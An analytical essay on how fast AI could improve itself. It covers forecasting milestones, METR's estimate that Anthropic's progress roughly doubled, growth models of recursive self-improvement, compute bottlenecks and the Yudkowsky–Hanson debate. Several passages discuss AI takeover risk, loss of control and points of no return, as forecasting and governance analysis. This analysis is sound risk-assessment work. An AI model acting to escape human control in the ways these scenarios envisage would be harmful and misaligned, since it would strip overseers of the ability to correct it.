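The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the earliest, the *automated coder*, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

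The next two milestones are closer to the old idea of a takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the *superhuman AI researcher* as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The time between them is a kind of takeoff duration, with a clearer start and end than "AGI to superintelligence".

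Defining milestones by whether a company would rather give up its people or its AI also deals with uneven abilities. An AI that was very bad at some parts of research and very good at others would count if the company did better with it overall. The drawback is that the choice is hypothetical, because a company can have both people and AI. Forecasters therefore have to use other evidence to estimate which it would give up.

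At first the group used METR's "time horizons" to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a given reliability. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the horizon had been growing faster than he expected. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. Because he had written both numbers down, readers could see that he had changed his view of what the job required as well as of the trend.

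By August the group wanted an alternative. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to start from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. An engineer who now works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as fast after the remainder doubles once and three times as fast after it doubles again.

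In November METR's estimate for Anthropic showed that Lifland and colleagues' forecasts had been too slow. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model-based forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times in November. They now put the speedup at 1.7. Someone who had forecast only a "fast takeoff" in August couldn't have found out by November that the forecast was too slow. All the forecasters in the group expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below.

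### The new words can blur too

"Recursive self-improvement" is a common term in these arguments, but people use it in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says "We are not there yet". Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that the world is in the early-to-middle stages of recursive self-improvement. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic uses the term for the end of the process and Linch uses it for the process itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be, which is a fair question when a model helps engineers train a different model.

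The AI policy writer Dean Ball also published a post in November on what to call recursive self-improvement and how to approach it. Mowshowitz, who discusses the post, accepts that the process has no single starting moment. He still finds it useful to talk about the point when it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people conflate several different things: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Many software teams, for example, now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and he thinks it unclear whether their users are much better off. He proposes regulating the fully closed loop, which has no people in it, and considers this more important and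 more practical than limiting compute or superintelligence. A regulator who adopted his proposal would need Anthropic's narrow definition of the term, because under Linch's definition the companies would already be breaking the rule.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the conclusion that AI will soon automate all AI research from the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until there is superintelligence. METR's findings moved him strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second. He thinks the second depends on whether AI's self-improvement is strong enough to keep accelerating when compute is fixed.

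An "intelligence explosion" can also take more than one shape. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The difference depends on the *generation time*, which is how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. Suppose every generation takes six months, and the improvements are twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold. Growth is faster than exponential, but ability is finite on every date. Now suppose the generations take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many would fit into twelve months, so even a steady twofold improvement would send ability to infinity by the end of the year. Real generation times can't shrink forever, but a company could record how quickly its own are shrinking.

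### Is Christiano still a "soft takeoff" advocate?

Christiano is probably the best-known advocate of a soft takeoff. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He also described a severe risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers went at full speed. He said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

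Someone who knew only the label would have guessed almost none of this. Even the label is doubtful under Christiano's 2018 test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling starts. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027, output grows 3 percent a year until then, and the first one-year doubling starts in November 2028. The last four-year period that could qualify began in November 2024. Output would be only about 9 percent higher after three years, so it would have to grow about 83 percent in the fourth. If it grew less than that, the takeoff would be fast. The takeoff could more easily be slow if factories and power stations held the economy back for several more years, but by then people might have lost control.

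Christiano may not have changed his mind very much. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing. The "soft takeoff" label still fits one part of his view, that weaker but already powerful AI comes before the most powerful kind. Today's research systems are an example, and his warning is partly a response to them. But he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. In his view, progress can be gradual and still leave very little usable warning.

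### Which decisions need which variable?

People choosing what to work on need to know how long takeoff will last in calendar time. A programme to train new safety researchers might pay off in a ten-year takeoff but be useless in a one-year takeoff. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months. It recommends that they press AI companies for a pause or lobby California's government, and that they lobby the federal government only if a major incident happens first.

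Those who have to respond in an emergency need to know the warning time, which can be much shorter than the takeoff. Mowshowitz separates the date when AI visibly takes over from the earlier *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Let $t_s$ be the date when the responsible people recognise the danger, $r$ the time they need to act, and $t_p$ the point of no return. They can respond only if

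$$t_s + r \leq t_p$$

If the point of no return is a year away, a company that can stop a training run in a day has time to respond, but a parliament that needs eighteen months to pass a law and put it into effect does not. The same takeoff is soft for the company and hard for the parliament, so forecasters who predict that the world will have "time to respond" need to specify who is responding.

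Developers who test their models for dangerous abilities need to know how abrupt progress is. Suppose an index of ability rises 2 points a month and a company tests every three months. The index can rise 6 points between tests, so the company should set its warning threshold at least 6 points below the level it considers dangerous. If the pace doubles, the company needs a margin of 12 points or a test every six weeks. Neither plan would protect against a single jump of 20 points, even if the whole takeoff lasted decades.

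Locality matters to governments deciding whom to regulate. If one project is going to get far ahead of the others, governments can concentrate on supervising it and protecting it from theft. If several are going to advance together, governments need rules that bind all of them, including those in other countries. Forecasters can't tell which will happen by studying the leading AI alone. Rice imagined someone introducing an AI capable of improving itself into a world with no other capable AI, and he thought even Christiano would then expect a single winner. The same AI might not win if its rivals had systems that were almost as good.

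## Can a single project sharply speed up its own progress?

A single project can speed up its own progress to some extent, and Anthropic probably has. In the year to October 2026 its models improved about twice as fast as before, and the main cause seems to be that AI was doing much of the research. It is less clear whether a project could keep speeding up until it had superintelligence. That depends on how quickly good ideas run out and whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computers to run experiments on.

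### A model of the loop

Let $S$ be the efficiency of a project's software, which includes its algorithms, training methods and data but not its chips. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour. A standard model from the economics of innovation gives the growth rate of $S$ as

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

The constant $a$ sets the overall pace, and the exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra labour helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by only 1.41, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work.

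The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder progress gets as the software improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers could make only once.

When people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as the project can hire. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the project run twice as many AI researchers. Labour then rises in step with $S$, and the growth rate becomes

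$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names three cases. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ ("self-sustaining acceleration"), is exponential at a steady rate if the two are equal ("knife-edge"), and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller ("fizzling out").

For example, let $\lambda$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.5. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the project has twice the labour, but progress is 1.41 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises 1.41-fold, and the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5, the third 6, the fourth 4.2 and the fifth 3. The whole infinite series takes

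$$\frac{12}{1-0.71} \approx 41 \text{ months}$$

Software can't improve infinitely, so something has to slow the progress before the 41 months are up, but that might happen very late. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take less than 40 months. The first two take half of the 41 months, so the acceleration would look modest for a long time.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this loop with hardware held constant. Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up before any feedback begins, because a company that had fully automated its research could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast. Progress could therefore speed up sharply at first even if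 the loop later dies out.

The size of the burst also depends on how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this distance in its model, along with the initial speedup and the returns to research.

### Do returns to research outweigh the difficulty?

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but past growth rates give their ratio. While software improves at a steady rate, the extra labour must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. If $g_S$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $g_L$ that of research effort, then $\lambda g_L = \beta g_S$, so

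$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_S}{g_L}$$

A ratio above 1 means the loop accelerates. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every six months, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. Cunningham and colleagues use rougher figures, in which software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, giving a ratio of 1.

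The answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list published figures ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the basic training of small models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. If research effort triples every year, the lowest figure gives a ratio of about 0.4, and the loop quickly dies out. The highest gives a ratio of 2.1, which makes the loop slightly faster than the 41-month example.

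Tadepalli criticizes the simple model for treating enough weak researchers as a substitute for one strong researcher. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

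A project can sharply speed up its own progress only if its AI's efficiency and capability both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the project can run huge numbers of AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the project has to spread the same chips across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion happened in 49 percent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion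 where he finds one.

Cunningham and colleagues study this question with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Gaining one point takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute. With a ratio of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

To compare this with recent experience, Cunningham and colleagues took two Claude models 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which works out to about 9 percent per point, since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. That rate is below 15 percent, even though the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

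An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. If a training run consists of two processes that each take ten days, and AI speeds up only one of them, the run can never take less than ten days. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

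### What if there aren't enough computers for experiments?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether labour can substitute for compute. A team with more time to think might choose its experiments better and need fewer of them, or it might produce a long list of good ideas and have to wait for compute to test them.

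The worked example in the table shows how much depends on this. $\lambda$ is still 1, $\beta$ is still 0.5, and compute for experiments is fixed.

| How labour and experiments combine | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour can replace experiments | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Both matter equally | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Extra labour is useless without more experiments | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

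In the second row, doubling the labour without adding experiments raises research output only 1.41-fold, which exactly offsets the extra difficulty. In the third row, more labour adds no output, so nothing offsets the growing difficulty.

Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to find out which case is closest to the truth. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they measured how far the companies had shifted spending towards it. They expressed the result as an *elasticity of substitution*, which is 0 when labour and compute can't replace each other at all and above 1 when they largely can.

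Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 using raw compute, but about zero using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that each experiment near their scale had become more expensive.

The evidence for either answer is thin. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio has changed much over time, their second result could be badly wrong.

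Forethought suggests that a project could get around the compute shortage with better algorithms. Each experiment would need less compute, so the project could run more of them on the same chips. But better algorithms also let the project train a more capable model on those chips, and an experiment near the scale of that model uses as much of the hardware as before. The workaround therefore helps most if the results of small experiments also hold for large models.

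Even reliable small tests may help only once. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a project can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. This speeds up progress, but in Whitfill and Wu's model it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

Some improvements in algorithms also seem to help large models more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, better software on fixed chips will eventually stop producing much better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may instead have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed chips, they might find other methods.

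Training also takes time. If each new model needs three months of training, a project can't produce a new generation every month, however many ideas it has. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could gradually shorten both training runs and experiments.

A real project can use its revenue to buy more chips, and it can move chips between uses. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments, so OpenAI presumably thought the extra labour was worth more than the lost experiments.

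### Yudkowsky's "keyhole"

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a loop of this kind was unlikely to produce a soft takeoff. He expected AI's improvements to itself either to peter out quickly or to explode. Gradual improvement would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He didn't think the steady progress of human technology was a good guide, because the human brains producing it had stayed roughly the same.

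In the model, the keyhole is the case where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are exactly equal. It is narrow if the question is whether growth speeds up or slows down in the very long run. It is much wider if the question is how many years a takeoff lasts, because the takeoff could still be soft if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ differed slightly. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take ten years when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, about seven and a half years when $\lambda$ is greater by 0.1, and about fourteen years when it is smaller by 0.1.

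These durations depend on the first doubling taking a year. If it took a month, the same ten doublings would take between about seven and fourteen months, and all three takeoffs could be hard. Yudkowsky could therefore be right to expect a hard takeoff even if returns were almost perfectly balanced, but because of the starting speed rather than his keyhole argument.

The best current estimate for efficiency is also close to the balance he thought so unlikely. If $\beta$ is 0.5, Tadepalli's return of 1.07 means that $\lambda$ is 0.535. Each doubling would take about 98 percent as long as the last, and a series that began with a 12-month doubling would need more than forty years to run away. But Tadepalli's interval includes both fizzling out and the 41-month explosion, so the estimate is weak evidence for a balance.

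Yudkowsky's argument also works best if nothing else is changing. A feedback loop that would die out on a fixed supply of chips can still produce steady progress while the project keeps buying more. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ may also change. Progress could accelerate while AI took over research tasks, then slow down when experiments or the limits of the software held it back. It could also start slowly and then accelerate if AI suddenly became able to do the last few tasks that had needed people.

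### How much has Anthropic sped up?

The most detailed evidence about a real project comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

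METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

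When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise no change in pace. Including internal models makes that harder to believe, and it raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

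A company can also speed up by using more compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI currently causes perhaps 80 percent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This guess is harder to check than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

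METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the most pessimistic row of the table above, in which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. If AI labour caused most of the speedup, extra labour must still have been useful.

But a pace that has doubled once may not keep doubling. If Anthropic stays at twice its old speed, it will make six years' worth of progress in the next three. If it goes twice as fast in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it will make fourteen years' worth. A single year of faster growth is consistent with both. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI might be improving more slowly at messier work.

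### Are researchers working ten times as fast?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She estimates a speedup of about tenfold, in three steps.

The first step is from overall progress to algorithms. Effective compute grows because of both training compute and better algorithms, and only the second has sped up. Let $P$ be the new overall pace as a multiple of the old one, and let $s$ be the share of the old growth that came from algorithms. Algorithmic progress must then have sped up by a factor of

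$$x = 1 + \frac{P-1}{s}$$

Assuming the pace has doubled, $x$ is 3 if algorithms used to supply half the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup.

The second step converts the speedup in algorithms into a speedup in labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI hasn't given them any more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, as in the middle row of the table above, so labour must speed up by a factor of $x^2$, or 4 to 9.

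The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A project that makes progress faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs more and more help from AI to keep up its new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the project would need a speedup of about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup, roughly twelvefold, from their internal models.

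She means that AI is as useful as giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people working side by side get in one another's way.

The squaring in the second step magnifies any error in the first. The next table shows the results of applying her first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half the growth and that AI caused the whole speedup.

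| Overall pace | Speedup in algorithms | Speedup in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 times (highest analysis) | 4.8 | 23 |

If AI caused only 80 percent of the rise to 1.9, the labour speedup falls from 7.8 to about 6. The balance between labour and experiments matters even more. A threefold speedup in algorithms requires labour to go 5.2 times as fast if labour counts for two-thirds of research output and experiments for one-third, but 27 times as fast if those weights are reversed.

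More direct measurements of researchers' output are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, the coding tools alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

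In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR gives reasons to doubt even those figures. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. If both that judgment and Cotra's estimate are correct, the staff must have sped up a great deal in six months.

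AI has become better at making research decisions as well as at writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. Recent models also beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they do badly at complex debugging.

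Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold speedup wouldn't show that the acceleration will compound. If labour counts for half of research output, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output. Spread over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues used, that gain averages about 7.5 percent per point, half of what they think a self-sustaining loop needs. The gain from the latest few points, which matter most for what happens next, may be much larger than this average.

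### Reasons to doubt the speedup

Part of the apparent speedup could come from extra compute, or from the way Anthropic measures its models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores at Mythos Preview, considers whether the model used more compute than the trend would predict. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new and larger class of models. If extra compute caused the jump, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's later finding about compute weakens this explanation for the year as a whole, but doesn't rule it out for one model.

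The same analysis suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests, which would make scores on its own index higher than on Epoch's independent one. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam was sceptical of taking the Mythos score at face value, and used Claude Opus to make it comparable with public scores. Comparing scores from different indices could exaggerate a new model's gain. Suppose an old model scores 150 on the public index and would score 155 on Anthropic's. If a new model scores 165 on Anthropic's, the real gain is 10 points, but comparing 165 with 150 gives 15.

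Naam's objection is weaker against METR's main estimate, because METR used Anthropic's index for both periods. If that index is always 5 points too high, the error cancels out. The error would matter if it had grown since October 2025, for example because Anthropic had started training its models on tasks more like the tests. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though it could have other causes.

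### Experiments in the physical world

Some limits on the speed of research don't depend on the researcher's intelligence. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that an AI still has to wait for the results of its experiments. A better researcher wastes fewer tests on bad ideas but can't make cells grow faster.

In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one at random. If a share $u$ of all the ideas are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

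$$p + (1-p)\,u$$

If one idea in twenty is useful, an ordinary researcher with $p = 0.1$ succeeds 14.5 percent of the time and a superintelligent one with $p = 0.9$ succeeds 90.5 percent of the time. The superintelligent researcher therefore makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. However rare useful ideas become, this advantage can't exceed a factor of 9, the ratio of the two values of $p$.

In his simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 900 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9 when tests were a hundred times faster. This limit on speed follows partly from his assumptions. All researchers in the model choose from the same kinds of idea and run tests of the same length, but a much more intelligent researcher might invent a quicker test or learn more from each result.

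Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. A training run is still an experiment that takes weeks or months, but it doesn't depend on biology or building a factory, and better software can shorten it. Slow physical experiments would therefore hinder a project less in improving its software than in using that software to, for example, develop new drugs or better chips.

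People can also add delays. When Luuk required slow authorisation for ten out of a hundred steps in the digital simulation, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Because the superintelligent researcher spent so little time on bad ideas, waiting for permission now took up nearly all of its time.

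## Do rival projects make rapid self-improvement by one of them less likely?

Rivals make it less likely that one project will improve itself rapidly while everyone else falls far behind. They do much less to prevent rapid self-improvement itself, and having more projects may even raise the chance that at least one of them achieves it. Arguments about competition often run three questions together:

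- Do rivals slow the self-improvement loop inside any one project?
- Will at least one project have a rapid loop?
- Will only one project have a rapid loop?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected fast growth, but they mostly disagreed about whether it would happen within a single project. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he puts the chance that a single hand-coded AI will suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky puts it at more than 10 percent.

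Hanson's argument has three premises: innovation consists of many small parts, most of a project's progress comes from outside it, and trade and copying spread the project's discoveries. If all three hold, a project that tried to get ahead of its rivals by improving itself would be competing with the combined efforts of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied to each premise.

### Many small improvements or one big one?

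Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools all help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

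He thought AI would be similar. He distinguished AI's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the many separate things it knows and can do. If AI mostly improves by gaining content, many developers can contribute and nobody gets far ahead. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million. Hanson considered that far too little, because a system able to take over a world of ten billion people would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person.

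That yardstick is crude, and it assumes that the AI starts as a single mind. A project with enough chips to run a million copies of a human-level AI would already have a factor of a million, and would need a further factor of ten thousand, or about thirteen doublings.

Yudkowsky replied that a single insight into how to learn can outweigh a great many other insights. The scientific method, for example, helped people gather every other kind of knowledge faster. He added that a human brain has mostly the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is about four times as large, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Hanson answered that people got ahead by using language and culture to pass on what they had learned, and that explaining their lead doesn't require a great improvement in the brain's design.

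AI progress since then fits Hanson's first premise fairly well, because most of the gains in efficiency have come from many small changes. He was still making the point in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears* says that a "foom" would require an AI to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude. The AI would also somehow have to become an agent.

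But a rapid loop could begin without one great discovery. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI researchers can speed up progress by finding many small improvements. Engelbart's team was too small to supply thousands of small insights, but a project that could run a million AI researchers would have a large community of builders and users of its own. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a single AI might produce as many innovations as a whole community of people. Hanson's first premise is therefore a good reason to doubt that one clever idea will decide everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that one project could improve itself quickly.

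### How much of a project's progress comes from outside?

Hanson had already made the argument about outside help in an email to a futurist list. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson points out that people share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with anyone else. Yet one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation still comes from ideas that people share with each other. An AI that was only somewhat better at sharing ideas internally would also innovate far more slowly than the whole economy. It would need an enormous advantage to improve rapidly in isolation.

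Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic behind this. Let $h$ be the share of a project's progress that comes from its own research, and let $k$ be the factor by which AI speeds up that research. If progress outside the project continues at its old rate, the project's new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is

$$(1-h) + hk$$

| Share of progress from inside | AI makes in-house research 1.5 times as fast | AI makes it 10 times as fast |
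|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.005 | 1.09 |
| 50 percent | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 100 percent | 1.5 | 10 |

A project that makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses gains almost nothing from a large improvement in its own research. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had been in roughly this position. Better tools for editing text helped his team a little, but most of the work still depended on people's brains, which the tools couldn't improve. An AI that could also do the outside engineers' work would make a larger share of the progress it uses, which would move it down the table.

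The same share varies along Drexler's continuum between a whole world improving its technology and a single system improving only itself. He expects AI to develop nearer the whole-world end. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) notes that AI can automate the tasks that make up AI research, which would speed up AI technology as a whole without any single agent having to rewrite itself. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes "an AI technology base" that advances "at AI speed" and says this can happen in small steps. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, says more bluntly that self-transforming agents "have no natural role in recursive improvement".

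This claim is about whether the self-improvement loop runs within one project or across many, and it allows the loop to be fast. Suppose a hundred projects each supply 1 percent of the progress that all of them use. If AI makes one project's research 1.5 times as fast, everyone's progress speeds up by half a percent. If AI does the same for all hundred, everyone's progress speeds up by 50 percent. A world near Drexler's shared end could therefore have a rapid takeoff, but it would be a global one.

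Today's projects rely partly on shared progress, since they buy chips from many of the same suppliers and read the same published research, but each also makes improvements that it keeps to itself. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of progress. If only 1 percent of that progress came from Anthropic's own research, that research would have had to become 101 times as productive to double the total, so the true share is probably much larger. This inference is loose, because outside researchers use AI too, and some of the acceleration may have come from them.

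### Can rivals use what one project finds?

Even a project that does nearly all its own research won't stay ahead for long if others can copy the results. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He argued that if two AIs both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect in different languages, even if they run the same code. If their designs also differ, an improvement to one may be useless to the other. He noted that AI programmers in 2008 could download examples for a program to learn from, but couldn't buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. He concluded that an AI's improvements to itself, and the further improvements they led to, would probably not spread to other projects.

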